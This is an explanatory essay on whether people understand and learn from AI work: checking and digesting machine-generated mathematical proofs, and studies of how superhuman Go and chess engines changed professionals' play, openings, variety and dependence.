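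For a problem like this, they write, a computer settles whether the proof is valid, but people have to decide "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". At first the two didn't quite match, because the formal theorem that OpenAI offered as a test was slightly too weak to show that the theory in question was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them.

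To notice that the theorem is too weak, an expert has to know what Yang–Mills theory must be like, but doesn't have to grasp why the proof works. The committee knew what the theory must be like before any machine was involved. Douglas and colleagues also found that OpenAI hadn't properly credited the earlier work behind the construction. Missing references are unfair to the people who did that work, and they make the proof harder to understand, because a reader can't trace an idea back to a paper that explains it. The committee now plans meetings to help other scientists understand the result.

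### Making the proofs readable

Researchers have made smaller results readable much faster. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links that connects every point in a network while keeping some total, such as the length of cable between towns, as small as possible. For decades, computer scientists looked for a method of finding one that uses no randomness and whose running time grows only in proportion to the number of links. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published such a method on 23 November 2026. In a blog post that month, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson quotes their statement that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI". The three researchers verified, simplified and clarified the ideas.

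Two other recent papers describe such work in more detail. *Flows in High Degree Places* (2026), on routing a network's traffic through a tree without overloading any link, reports that Claude Opus 5.5 found the first algorithm. The authors simplified how it divides up the network, replaced one of its parts with a known technique, and connected a second AI result with earlier work. In *A Low-Diameter Nash-Williams–Tutte Theorem* (2026), the authors had already shown how to find almost k separate trees with certain properties in a network when they asked GPT-6 Astra whether they could do better. It suggested that they could get all k and outlined an approach. After studying the approach, they wrote a proof with a substantially different structure.

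Someone who can rebuild a proof in a different way almost certainly understands it, since copying wouldn't be enough. Rebuilding a proof this way is a demanding version of testing a chess player's understanding with altered cases. However, the authors are describing their own work, and they also used AI to help check or proofread it.

Other researchers used the spanning-tree method within days. Khanna, Putterman and Song had proved that a fixed number of comparisons between link costs for each link in the network is always enough, and a follow-up paper soon put that number at 944. Zadeh (2026), in *Lowerbound for Minimum Spanning Tree*, adapted part of their method and reduced the number to 5.824 before the end of the month. He also proved that every method needs more than 1.641 comparisons per link in the worst case.

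Zadeh introduces the second result with an example that readers can check by hand, which machine-checked proofs often lack. The example has six points with a link between every two, 15 in all. The points form two groups of three. The links inside one group are the cheapest, those inside the other are the next cheapest, and the nine between the groups are the most expensive. The cheapest tree leaves out the most expensive link in each group and uses the cheapest link between the groups. Even someone who knows the groups needs 2 + 2 + 8 = 12 comparisons, two to find the most expensive of the three links in each group and eight to find the cheapest of the nine between them.

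But a method must work without being given the groups in advance, and there are ten ways to form them, so it must be able to reach at least 10 × 2¹² = 40,960 different outcomes. Fifteen comparisons with two possible answers each can distinguish only 2¹⁵ = 32,768 outcomes, so the method needs at least 16, which is more than one per link. The full proof divides much larger networks in this way at 40 successive levels. The details are hard, but a reader who has followed the small case will understand their purpose.

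Quick follow-up papers would once have been good evidence that people had understood the original idea. They are weaker evidence now, because a model may have carried the idea over to the new problem, and the human authors might not have managed it alone. *Linear Single-Source Shortest Path, Almost* (2026), which cites the spanning-tree paper and tackles a related problem, acknowledges that GPT-6.2 Astra and other models helped with some of the proofs.

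### What is a solved problem worth?

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that a group of 10,000 AI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem (Quanta Magazine, *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*). The agents showed that the standard equations for flowing liquids and gases can "blow up", meaning some quantity becomes infinite. Three days later, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, published a declaration objecting to how AI companies were approaching such problems. Tao (2026) explains in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* that the declaration came out of a week of discussions and that the signatories thought it too urgent to wait for wider consultation.

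*25 Fields Medallists Jointly Warn* (Yicai, 2026) summarizes the medallists' argument. They accept that AI can solve major problems, but argue that mathematicians value famous problems because solving one has usually required new concepts and methods. Other mathematicians then explain and simplify these until students can learn them, which may take decades. A solved problem is therefore a sign of understanding, but AI companies have made solving problems the goal. If they produce true-or-false verdicts ever faster, there may be no time to write the proofs up properly, find the new ideas in them and credit earlier work.

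Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) that these objections "will not age well". He agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding but argues that what counts as understanding changes. Mathematicians once relied on geometric constructions, and later accepted symbolic calculation and computer-assisted proofs. The original proof of the classification of finite simple groups is spread over thousands of pages, more than any one person can fully absorb. He thinks interpreting an AI's proof may take "a village of mathematicians", and that this isn't necessarily a flaw.

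The classification is a weaker precedent for machine proofs than it looks, because each part of it had an author who understood that part, even though no one person understood the whole. A machine's proof may have parts that no one understands on the day it appears. People may come to understand them later, and not every machine proof has this problem. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* reports that when an OpenAI model solved the 80-year-old "unit distance" problem in geometry in May 2026, experts called its method "clever" and "elegant" in comments published with the announcement.

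The answer alone is also more useful for some problems than for others. An engineer can use a faster algorithm without knowing why it works. Mathematicians had already proved many theorems by assuming the Riemann hypothesis, and all of these became unconditional at once. But physicists had been using Yang–Mills theory successfully for decades without doubting that it made sense, so they learned little from being told that it exists, and most of what they could gain is in the proof.

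The two sides differ less about the value of understanding than about whether people will keep up. The medallists think that ideas from a machine will come to life only if mathematicians develop them and fit them into the rest of the subject, which is the work Nguyen's village would do. The spanning-tree paper suggests that people can do this quickly when the result is short and close to what they know, but the Yang–Mills committee needed a month just to be sure of the theorem. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, have a similar worry about translating existing mathematics into Lean. They support a careful, coordinated effort but warn that a rushed one would probably do lasting damage.

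A community willing to explain machine proofs still needs new members. According to the declaration, mathematicians give students problems mainly so that they develop the abilities research requires. A student who gets the answers from a machine may never develop those abilities, and could then be of little help in explaining later machine proofs.

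## Whether experts play better without the machine

Nobody can yet measure whether machine-written proofs are making mathematicians better or worse at their own work, but the effect of machines on professional Go players is much easier to study. Tournaments ban engines, so the moves show how well players perform unaided, and archives of these games go back decades before the first superhuman program.

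Players can improve by memorising an engine's moves and repeating them when the same position comes up. They can also learn to judge positions more as the engine does, so that they choose better moves in positions they have never studied. Players win games both ways, and Shin Jin-seo beat KataGo with a memorised corner sequence, but only better judgement helps when the opponent replies unexpectedly.

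### Seventy-one years of graded moves

Shin and colleagues used KataGo to grade 5,857,513 decisions that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. Each decision's quality score is 100 minus the gap in winning chance between KataGo's move and the player's. KataGo simulated 10,000 continuations for each decision, about 58 billion in all.

The researchers graded only the first 60 moves of each game, because earlier work had found that players learned from AI mainly at that stage. They also adjusted for differences between players, so that a few unusually strong newcomers would not look like general progress.

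The quality of play hardly changed for 66 years, though the researchers had expected decades of study to bring some progress. It then rose sharply after 2016–17, when AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol and the first superhuman programs became available. A slow improvement that began long before would not produce this pattern, so the timing is good evidence that the programs contributed. It doesn't show whether players remembered more or judged better.

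### Did new moves overtake familiar ones?

Shin and colleagues also measured how early each game departed from all earlier ones. A novel move is the first move that makes a game's sequence one that nobody has recorded before, and

novelty = 60 − number of the novel move

A game that becomes new on move 8 scores 52 for novelty, and one that becomes new on move 15 scores 45. Novelty should fall slowly over the years, because every tournament adds sequences that a later game might repeat. It did fall, but it jumped after 2016–17. The jump doesn't mean that players became more different from each other, and *The dual edges of AI* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025) links AI to less diversity in professional play.

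To connect novelty with quality, Shin and colleagues estimated

quality = β₁ × (after AI) + β₂ × (novel move) + β₃ × (after AI) × (novel move) + player and move-number effects

where each bracket is 1 if the description applies and 0 if it doesn't. They found β₁ = 0.598, β₂ = −0.608 and β₃ = 0.515. Adding these up gives the average quality of each type of move, compared with that of ordinary moves before AI:

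| | Before AI | After AI | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novel moves | −0.608 | +0.505 | 1.113 |
| All other moves | 0 | +0.598 | 0.598 |

Novel moves improved almost twice as much as the others and nearly matched them, but were still 0.093 points worse. This difference is small but probably real, because it is more than 2.7 standard errors from zero even on the least favourable assumption about how the errors in β₂ and β₃ are related.

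After the AI victories, novel moves contributed more per move to the increase in decision quality than known moves did, as Shin and colleagues wrote, but they did not become better than the other moves. Scientific American's *AI's Victories in Go Inspire Better Human Game Playing* instead reported that novel moves contributed more to decision quality itself than known moves did.

The regression gives limited support to the claim in the paper's title that AI can improve decisions "by increasing novelty". A game has only one novel move in this sense, so such moves make up about one in 60 of the graded decisions. An improvement of 1.113 points in one decision out of 60 raises the average by about 0.02 points, so novel moves directly account for only about 3% of the total rise of about 0.61 points. They may also have helped indirectly, by leading to positions that players then handled better,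 but the regression doesn't measure that. Shin and colleagues leave open whether AI raised novelty and novelty then raised quality.

### Looking for improvement where memory can't help

If professionals had only memorised the engine's moves, their play should not have improved in situations where memory is useless. Shin and colleagues looked for several such situations.

They first excluded every decision that matched KataGo's top choice, about 40% of the total. The remaining moves couldn't have been copies of that choice, yet their quality also rose after 2016–17.

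The researchers then divided the games into blocks of ten moves. By move 21, 99% of games no longer match any recorded sequence, so a player can hardly have memorised the best move for the whole board. Move quality rose in the first 20 moves, but also between moves 21 and 50.

They also found that players' replies to unexpected moves improved. These are replies made just after an opponent departs from a sequence in which both players had followed KataGo's first choices, so they can't come from a memorised series of best moves.

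The researchers used similar reasoning for novelty. Novel moves came earlier even when they differed from KataGo's choice. But a move that looks novel in the archive may be one the player saw an engine make at home. So the researchers had a superhuman program play against itself, added 600,000 of its moves to the archive as if they had been played just before AI arrived, and recalculated novelty. The jump in novelty hardly changed. But at 60 moves a game, 600,000 moves are only about 10,000 games, a small sample of what engines can show professionals who use them every day.

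Shin and colleagues conclude that memorisation can't explain all of the improvement. This is a cautious claim, because it would be true even if most of the improvement came from memory.

### How Go players memorise

In the blog post *Can superhuman AI help us improve?*, a competitive Go player who practises with AI rejects even the cautious claim. The player accepts the measure of quality but argues that the tests are based on a misunderstanding of what Go players memorise.

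Chess players often memorise whole positions, because a pawn on the far side of the board can turn a good move into a mistake. Go players memorise joseki, standard sequences for one corner or side. Early in the game these areas barely affect each other, so a player can know the right move in the top left without having seen the rest of the board. If a player has learned 30 sequences and any of them could appear in any of the four corners, they can combine in 30⁴ = 810,000 ways. Nearly all of these boards would be new to the player, who could still play them from memory.

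The player describes a practice game in which, on move 7, the sequence stopped matching any game in a database of 80,000. By move 36, both sides had still played only moves they had memorised in their local settings.

If this is typical, the tests of later moves and of unexpected replies don't rule out memory, because a new board can consist entirely of familiar corners. The test that leaves out KataGo's first choices doesn't rule it out either. According to the player, the opening almost always offers more than ten moves that engines and people consider about equally good, and strong players know many of them, so someone who plays KataGo's fourth choice may also have learned it from an engine. Remembering corners would also weaken the test with the added AI games, since a player could copy a corner from an engine's game and still have a board that appears in none of the 10,000.

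The player then questions how much the improvement matters, since a game usually lasts about 240 moves and the player makes only five to ten real decisions before move 60 in a typical tournament game. As the player reads it, the earlier study found no progress after move 60, when games are normally decided. The player concludes that AI has had minimal impact on human performance, and that professionals copy patterns from the engine but don't understand them well enough to play better later in the game.

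The blog post also reports that, on an empty board, the player's computer gives White a 60% chance of winning with 7.5 points of compensation for moving second, and a 44% chance with 6.5. One point of territory at the start of a game is therefore worth about 16 percentage points. Each player makes 30 of the first 60 moves, so an average gain of 0.6 percentage points per move adds up to 18, or slightly more than one point of territory. The conversion is rough because the value of a point changes during the game, but it suggests that the gain is modest, though not trivial, since half a point can decide a professional game.

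### What can be said in reply

The player seems to put the end of the improvement too early. Shin, Kim and Kim (2021, *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence*) count each player's moves separately, so the improvement they found in the first 50 moves covers roughly the first 100 moves of the game. They also found that professionals were furthest behind the engine between their own moves 31 and 60, so the improvement extends into the hardest part of the game. By then the corners have usually started to affect each other, and a memorised corner sequence is a less reliable guide. But they found no improvement from each player's 51st move on, and this still needs an explanation.

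Part of the explanation may be how both studies measure quality. The player points out that winning chances are a poor measure of mistakes once one side is far ahead, because someone with a 10% chance of winning can't lose more than 10 percentage points, however bad the move. A small mistake in an even opening can therefore count for more than a large one in a lopsided endgame. The player argues that this exaggerates early mistakes, but it could also hide improvements late in the game. If professionals now lose two fewer points on the board in endgames that are already decided, their winning chances would barely change. Researchers could check this by grading the same moves by KataGo's forecast of the points lead. But professionals are furthest behind in the early middle game, so the measure clearly still detects mistakes there, and a lack of progress just after that stage is harder to attribute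 to the measure.

The objection is strongest against the memorisation tests. A board position that is new as a whole may be familiar in every corner, and Shin and colleagues' tests can't distinguish such a position from one that is new throughout. But the player hasn't shown that the moves came from memory. One practice game and a player's experience make this plausible for many openings, but they don't establish how much of the improvement in thousands of professional games came from joseki.

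A better test would check whether players improved on decisions where the stones near the move form a pattern that appears in no earlier game or published engine analysis. Researchers could also show professionals a familiar corner and change a stone elsewhere so that the usual reply becomes a mistake. A player who had internalised the engine's judgement would notice the difference instead of making the usual reply from memory.

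### Who gained most

Choi and colleagues found that professionals closed almost a third of their gap to the engine after a strong program became public in February 2017, and that younger players gained most. In the first 30 moves of each game, players under 27 improved by 0.20 to 0.27 percentage points more per move than older players, depending on how the researchers allowed for differences between players. When they divided players into three age groups, the youngest gained 0.34 points more than the oldest, and the middle group gained 0.25 more.

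Older players could use the same programs, so this comparison probably understates the effect of AI. Young players might have been improving faster for other reasons, but Choi and colleagues found no difference in improvement between the groups before the program's release.

Players at every skill level improved. The gap to the engine fell by up to 49% for the weakest players and up to 45% for the strongest tenth, so the weaker ones caught up slightly. Chinese and Korean professionals improved more than Japanese ones. Choi and colleagues think this is because Japanese professionals had less exposure to the programs. As evidence, they cite Google's index of searches for AlphaGo, which was 100 in China, 92 in South Korea and 4 in Japan.

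Nobody has records of which individual players studied with an engine, so these comparisons use age, country and army service as substitutes. Each substitute has its own weakness, but the three results agree in direction, which makes it hard to attribute the improvement to something else that happened at the same time.

The younger players also won more of their games against older players, rising from 53.1% before the release to 58.5% afterwards. After allowing for rank and other differences, Choi and colleagues put the gain at 2.4 percentage points. Win rates are useful evidence because they don't depend on an engine's evaluation of the moves. However, better play in the first 30 moves accounts for only about 19% of the extra wins. The rest may have come from better moves later in the game, which would count against the blog post's conclusion, or from something unrelated to AI.

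### Copying the first choice

Choi and colleagues also measured move matching, which is how often a player's moves coincide with an engine's first choice. It rose after the release, and the increase was 3.1 percentage points larger for younger players than for older ones. The difference was 2.5 points when they counted moves that matched any of the engine's top three choices, and 1.8 points for the top five.

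Choi and colleagues take this as proof that the players learned from AI. It is good evidence of that, but it also looks a good deal like memorisation. Better judgement should mainly lead to fewer poor moves, as rated by the engine, which would raise the share of moves in the engine's top five by about as much as the share of first choices. Instead, more than a third of the younger players' extra first choices seem to have replaced moves already in the top five. When several opening moves are about equally good, a preference for exactly the engine's first choice suggests that players remember seeing it.

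But players also made fewer serious mistakes. Choi and colleagues count a move as an error if it lowers the player's winning chance by at least 10 percentage points compared with the player's previous move. Errors in the first 30 moves fell by about a third, and the largest drop in winning chance in a game shrank by 22%. Such errors were rare. Over the whole period, each player made about one every eight games. Players can avoid them through either memory or judgement.

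The results for later moves agree better with memory. When Choi and colleagues extended their comparison of age groups from the first 30 moves to the first 180, the younger players' advantage fell from 0.203 to 0.050 points per move. The second figure is an average that includes the first 30 moves. If all games lasted that long, the advantage over the later 150 moves would be

(180 × 0.050 − 30 × 0.203) / 150 ≈ 0.02

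or about a tenth of the advantage in the opening. The younger players probably learned something that helped them later in the game, but much less than they learned about how to begin it.

### Practice partners and teachers

Choi and colleagues conclude that players learned from the superior advice of later programs, not from the extra practice that engines gave them. They tested this by looking at Crazy Stone, a Go program released in 2015 that was much weaker than professionals, and found no improvement after its release.

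Crazy Stone isn't a very good test of this, because it was too weak to give professionals any practice. Its rating was just under 2000, while the best humans were rated around 3800. By the Elo formula, a player 1800 points behind would score about three points in 100,000 games. The result shows that professionals don't benefit from a far weaker opponent, but they might still benefit from an equal one.

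Early chess computers are a better test of practice, because many players were about as strong as the computers. *Training with AI* (Gaessler and Piezunka, 2023) compares Western European and Soviet players, using data on more than 20,000 players and 500,000 tournament games. According to Choi and colleagues' summary of the results, only players weaker than the computers benefited. This also fits the failure of Crazy Stone, since every professional was stronger than it was.

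The early computers gave even less information than modern engines, recommending a single move without evaluations or alternatives. They still helped, which suggests that some of the benefit of a modern engine may come from having an opponent that is always available. However, professional Go players already had plenty of strong human partners, so practice is less likely to explain their improvement.

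Training against a computer also had a drawback. Gaessler and Piezunka found that players didn't learn to exploit typical human mistakes, because the computers didn't make them. The Go studies can't measure this part of unaided skill. KataGo's grades are based on engine-like play from both sides, so a move that sets a trap most people would fall into may get a low grade even though it is an excellent choice against a human. If professionals have become worse at choosing such moves, the change would show up in the studies as an improvement.

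### Did chess players take up AlphaZero's ideas?

In Go, superhuman strength and a new style of play arrived together, so it is hard to say which of them helped human players. Chess players had already had superhuman engines for years when AlphaZero appeared in 2017, so if their play changed after that, the likely cause is how AlphaZero played rather than its superhuman strength.

The economists Julio González-Díaz and Ignacio Palacios-Huerta used AlphaZero's arrival in this way. In their abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *AlphaZero Ideas* (2022), they ask whether AI can produce, from scratch, ideas that improve human understanding. They say their study provides the first causal evidence that an AI trained without human examples affects how people produce ideas.

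A causal claim requires separating AlphaZero's influence from everything else that changed in chess at about the same time. DeepMind published some of AlphaZero's games but never released the program. Other neural-network engines, such as Leela, soon followed, and players could use them to analyse positions at home. A player who began to push the rook's pawn in 2019 may have got the idea from AlphaZero's games, from Leela, or from an opponent who had studied either.

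Top players say that AlphaZero influenced them. Doknjas reports in *How the AI Revolution Impacted Chess (1/2)* that Carlsen named it as an inspiration for his remarkable results in 2019. Carlsen's account is good evidence of where some of his ideas came from, but it doesn't show how much they improved his play, because he had been world champion since 2013. To measure the improvement, researchers would have to grade his moves in positions where he used the new ideas and compare them with his earlier moves in similar positions.

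### More of the board left unsettled

The style of professional Go has also changed. In older games, players tended to settle one area before starting a fight in another. Cerioli and colleagues found that professionals now leave more of the board unsettled at once, and they attribute this to AI.

Their measure begins with KataGo's forecast of who will own each point at the end of the game. They divide the board into groups of stones and contested areas. Then they add a stone at a random empty point, see how the forecasts change, and repeat this many times. Two groups are strongly linked if the same added stones tend to change the forecasts for both. Links are also stronger between nearby groups and for large contested areas.

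The result is a table with the strength of every link. The researchers reduce it to one number, its largest eigenvalue, which they call tension. Two groups joined by a link of strength 1 have a tension of 1, and three groups with every pair linked at that strength have a tension of 2. High tension means a single move can affect many parts of the board.

One study measured tension in about 150 professional Go games for each four-year period from 1980 to 2026. Tension was fairly stable until 2007, rose after 2008, peaked in 2016–2019 and then stayed high. Since 2016, the level of tension in professionals' games has been close to that of the engine Leela Zero, though slightly lower in the middle of the game.

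Cerioli and colleagues argue that general improvement can't explain the rise in tension, because better players usually have less of it in their games. Beginners have the most, since they start fights everywhere and leave weak groups behind, and tension falls steadily as amateurs get stronger. But a pattern among amateurs of different ranks might not hold for professionals of different generations, whose games may have changed for other reasons.

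The main problem for the causal claim is that the rise began eight years before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. Cerioli and colleagues point out that early programs such as Crazy Stone appeared at about the start of the rise. Yet Choi and colleagues found that even the 2015 version of Crazy Stone was far weaker than professionals and did not improve their moves, so an earlier version seems unlikely to have changed their style. The rise may have begun with a new generation of players, a change in fashion or a different mix of tournaments in the sample. Whatever began it may have continued after 2016, in which case AI caused only part of the later increase.

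The statistics don't separate these possibilities. Cerioli and colleagues fit a straight line to all 47 years and find a clear upward trend in tension (p = 0.002), but a straight line can't show whether tension rose faster once AI arrived. Testing that would require comparing the years after 2016 with a continuation of the trend that began in 2008. Their four-year periods give them only two points for estimating that trend, 2008–2011 and 2012–2015.

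The evidence that AI improved the quality of moves is stronger. Quality was flat until 2016, and players with less access to engines improved less. A change that began in 2008 could not easily explain both results. But the tension study shows that professional Go was already changing before AlphaGo, so a simple comparison of games before and after 2016 can wrongly attribute other changes to AI.

Greater tension might also explain why professionals don't seem to have improved in the middle game. Cerioli and colleagues found that people make more errors in balanced positions as fights accumulate. If today's players make as many mistakes as their predecessors but in harder positions, they have become better at handling such positions, but a graph of average move quality would not show it. Researchers could test this by comparing mistakes made before and after 2016 in positions with the same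 tension.

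## Changes in preparation, variety and dependence

Professional Go players improved most in the opening, and engines have also changed their daily work most there. Players used to learn openings from teachers, books and each other. Now they prepare with engines, which recommend much the same moves to everyone.

### A professional's working day

*A decade after AlphaGo AI trained Go players are all thinking alike* (Griffin, 2026) reprints Michelle Kim's interviews with Korean players for MIT Technology Review. Shin Jin-seo opens KataGo every morning. A blue spot marks the move it recommends, and he rearranges the stones to try to find out why. Before a match he spends most of his waking hours on this, which he calls "almost like an ascetic practice". *The Third Go "Human–Machine War" Begins* (Yangcheng Evening News, 2026) reports that he spends more than ten hours a day with AI, and that other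 professionals spend several hours a day playing against engines and analysing games.

Even extensive preparation can fail within a few moves. After losing the first game of his match with KataGo, Shin said that the third move had taken him completely by surprise. He said that all his preparation was useless after two moves and that he had even wanted to ask for a new game.

Kim Chae-young, one of the strongest women in Go, learned the game from her father, also a professional. When engines arrived, she had to abandon everything she "had learned before", because much of her intuition turned out to be wrong. She says she learns from KataGo more by developing a gut feeling than by reasoning about each move. Nam Chi-hyung, a professor of Go at Myongji University, thinks even top players haven't yet worked out the general principles behind the engine's moves.

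Engines also do part of the teacher's job. For decades, ambitious players trained under top male professionals and played their hardest games in male circles that women found difficult to enter. Nam says that women can now get much better training by studying with AI. Kim says engines showed her how often the top men make mistakes, which "broke the psychological barrier". In 2022 Choi Jeong became the first woman to reach the final of a major international tournament, where she lost to Shin. Results like this fit Nam's account, but a few successes aren't enough to establish how much of the change is due to engines.

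Chess players have worked with engines for longer. Grandmasters keep computer files of opening analysis, which they check with an engine and extend before playing each opponent. They also review their games with the engine afterwards. The files grow quickly because they have to cover the opponent's choices. If the opponent has three plausible replies at each of ten turns, a complete file has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 lines. Nobody can memorise that many the night before a game, so a large part of preparation is deciding which lines to learn.

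The engine's first choice isn't always the best move to prepare, because the opponent has probably prepared for it with the same engine. A grandmaster may prefer the engine's third choice if it is harder to answer at the board. Opinions differ on how much players should rely on engine preparation. One commenter on *how go players disempower themselves to ai* describes chess players who know long sequences of computer moves and flounder as soon as the sequence ends. Another commenter quotes a top chess player who sees nothing wrong with relying on engines, since the goal of playing chess "is to win chess games" and not to create art.

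### Why Lee Sedol retired

Lee Sedol, who wanted to create art, retired in November 2019, three years after losing to AlphaGo. He told the Yonhap news agency that even if he became the number one, "there is an entity that cannot be defeated" (quoted in *Is AI Making Mastery Obsolete?*). He told The New York Times in a 2024 interview that he "could no longer enjoy the game" (quoted in *Defeated by A.I., a Legend in the Board Game Go Warns*, 2024).

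He explained why in other interviews. He told Michelle Kim that he had learned Go as an art, and that copying moves "from an answer key" isn't art. He used to inspire fans by advancing the game's techniques, and that reason for playing was gone. In Blue Roof Politics' *Lee Se-dol, Go Champion, Looks Back on Defeating AI*, he calls Go since AlphaGo "a game with a predetermined answer" and asks what role a professional could have in such a game.

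Being weaker than a machine doesn't seem enough to explain Lee's decision. Chess players have been weaker than engines since the 1990s, and according to The Decoder, Garry Kasparov and Magnus Carlsen regard the engines as instructive. Lee's complaint about discovery is harder to answer. A strong new move that a professional found in 2015 was new to the Go world, but today anyone with a free program may already have seen it. This matters less to players who mainly want to win or understand the game better. Shin, for instance, says AI gives him a reason to keep improving.

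Lee has become more positive. In March 2026 he demonstrated a Go program in the hotel where he had played AlphaGo and said that people and AI were entering "an era of collaboration" (Korea JoongAng Daily's *Can't stop AI in Go*). An AI company hosted that event, so he had some reason to be polite. But in September, according to Financial News, he said that Go shows how quickly people improve when they learn from AI, and compared the difference between his own strength and Shin's to that between heaven and earth.

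### Two measures of variety

The Chinese champion Ke Jie complained in 2021 that he found it "very tiring and painful" to watch the same opening moves again and again. Shin and colleagues found that, once AI arrived, professional games departed from all earlier games after fewer moves. Both can be true, because players today can play differently from past players while still playing like each other.

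Imagine ten players who each use a different traditional opening. The next year, all ten switch to one new opening that an engine recommends. Every player has broken with tradition, but the group now has one opening instead of ten. A common measure of variety within a group is the effective number of openings:

effective number = 1 / Σ pᵢ²

where pᵢ is the share of games with opening i. Ten openings with 10% each give 1/0.1 = 10. If one opening has 70% and three others have 10% each, the result is 1/0.52, or about 1.9. The players still use four openings, but a spectator would mostly see one.

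### The same sequences in every corner

Choi and colleagues measured both kinds of change in *The dual edges of AI*. They searched 69,996 professional games from 2003 to 2021 for corner sequences, which they defined as the first eight alternating moves in the corner where the first fight takes place. They compared the years before and after February 2017, when the Go engine Leela became public.

| | Before Leela | After Leela |
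|---|---|---|
| Share of the sequence that later became the most common | almost 0% | up to 18.7% |
| Combined share of each year's four most common sequences | 8–13% | up to 37% |
| Σ pᵢ² | about 0.005 | about 0.05 |
| Effective number of sequences (1 / Σ pᵢ²) | about 200 | about 20 |

Players therefore abandoned tradition while becoming more alike. Much of the convergence may come from one sequence, the new favourite. At its peak share of 18.7%, it alone would contribute 0.187² = 0.035 to a sum of squared shares of about 0.05.

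All professionals could use the new engines, so there was no comparison group, but the timing is still good evidence that engines caused the change. The four most common sequences had kept a small, stable share for about 15 years, through the rise of several star players and the spread of weaker Go software. Their share roughly tripled just after the release. The new sequences are also more balanced than the old ones, measured by each player's chance of winning. This is expected if players took them from engines, but it means the players gave up variety for moves that are probably better.

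Players now spend less clock time on these sequences and more later in the game, as one would expect if they had studied the sequences at home.

The strongest players converged most on the same sequences. In 2021, the ten most common sequences made up 66.8% of those that the top tenth of professionals started, compared with 52.6% for the bottom tenth. Choi and colleagues think stronger players can make more use of unexplained moves because they understand them better. But top players may instead have more time to memorise sequences, or face opponents who punish outdated ones more severely.

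### Four centuries of first moves

Engines changed the very first moves much less. In *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, Beheim (2025) examined 118,348 games between people from 1600 to 2024, looking mainly at Black's first move and White's reply. There are 16,902 possible pairs of these moves if mirror images and rotations count as the same. Players used only 256 of them, and the eight most common cover 90% of the games.

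Beheim measures variety with a different effective number:

effective number = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ)

It gives rare openings more weight than the formula with squares does. Recent years have far more recorded games than early ones, which would make the recent years look more varied. Beheim therefore drew 100 games at random from each period and calculated the number, did this 100 times, and averaged the results.

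Variety peaked at 25.7 effective pairs between 1868 and 1945, a period that included a burst of opening experiments by young Japanese professionals in the 1930s. Most of those openings disappeared after the Second World War. Variety rose again in the 1970s and 1980s, then fell to its lowest level in 2012, four years before AlphaGo beat Lee. Variety rose moderately when superhuman engines arrived.

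Beheim also measured how much the mix of openings changed from one year to the next. The mix can change a lot without becoming more varied, as when everyone swaps one favourite for another. The yearly change jumped in 2018 and then returned to its level before AlphaGo.

So AI didn't cause the long decline in the variety of first moves. Beheim connects it with how players are organised. Variety after the war was highest when there were many small communities, and fell as they merged into a few large ones. In a large, well-connected community, a good idea spreads quickly and players drop the alternatives before developing them. This explanation is plausible, but travel, the internet and the rules of the game were changing too, and the data can't separate their effects.

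The two studies' findings about AI seem to conflict because the studies measure different things. The first two stones usually go into separate corners, while the sequences that Choi and colleagues studied are eight moves of close fighting in one corner. Players can therefore start a game just as they did in 2012 and then all play the same new sequence. Beheim also mapped the first 50 moves of each game and found no new clusters after AlphaGo, but a game's place on the map depends mostly on its first two or three moves, so a new corner sequence might hardly change it.

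The first two moves may also have needed little correction. Engines that learned without human games chose opening moves similar to those people had settled on over centuries. Beheim takes this as a sign that generations of players had together worked out how to open well.

Science may be losing variety, as Go has. University of Chicago's *New research shows how AI tools are expanding individual capabilities* reports that adopting AI helps scientists' careers but shrinks the range of topics they study by 4.63%. This happens because scientists move to fields with plenty of data, where AI tools work best, whereas Go lost variety because players all take advice from similar engines.

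### Shuffling the pieces

Chess players can make opening files useless by randomising the starting position. Former world champion Bobby Fischer introduced this format, usually called Chess960 or Freestyle chess, in 1996, when players were already complaining about memorised openings. A random draw shortly before the game decides the order of the pieces behind the pawns, which is the same for both sides. The bishops must start on squares of opposite colours, and the king between the rooks.

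Under these rules, there are 4 × 4 ways to place the bishops. The queen can then go on any of the six remaining squares, and there are 10 ways to put two knights on the five squares left after that. The last three squares must hold a rook, the king and the other rook, in that order, so there are 4 × 4 × 6 × 10 = 960 starting positions. If a file for one position has 59,049 lines, a player would need about 57 million lines to cover all 960 positions.

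Engines are superhuman in these positions too, and players can still train with them. But players can't know which position they will get, so they have to learn ideas that work in many. The format therefore tests understanding in new positions from the first move, whereas in ordinary chess a grandmaster may play 15 or 20 moves from memory.

FIDE, the international chess federation, held world championships in the format in 2019, when Wesley So won, and in 2022, when Hikaru Nakamura won. Freestyle Chess, a private company co-founded by Carlsen, later set up its own tour and quarrelled with FIDE over who could award the world title. The two held a joint world championship in Weissenhaus, Germany, in February 2026, which Carlsen won. He also leads the rating list for ordinary chess. His success in both suggests that his strength doesn't depend mainly on memorised lines, although one short event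 is weak evidence.

Freestyle chess is now an established format, but it hasn't replaced ordinary chess. The traditional world championship still uses the usual starting position, so professionals need their opening files as much as before. Shuffling the pieces also discards knowledge that people value, such as the named openings that amateurs study and recognise in grandmasters' games. Some of the 960 starting positions give White a larger advantage than others do.

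### When help lowers unaided skill

Dependence here means a fall in unaided skill caused by working with a machine. Players can rely on an engine's lines without becoming worse at chess or Go. To show dependence, researchers have to measure people's unaided skill before and after they start working with the machine, and rule out other causes of any decline.

The best-known attempt comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor guides a camera through the large intestine and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Some clinics use a program that draws a box on the screen around possible adenomas. The program gives no reason for the box, but it isn't clearly superhuman. It can mark only what the doctor brings into view, and the doctor must judge whether the mark is right.

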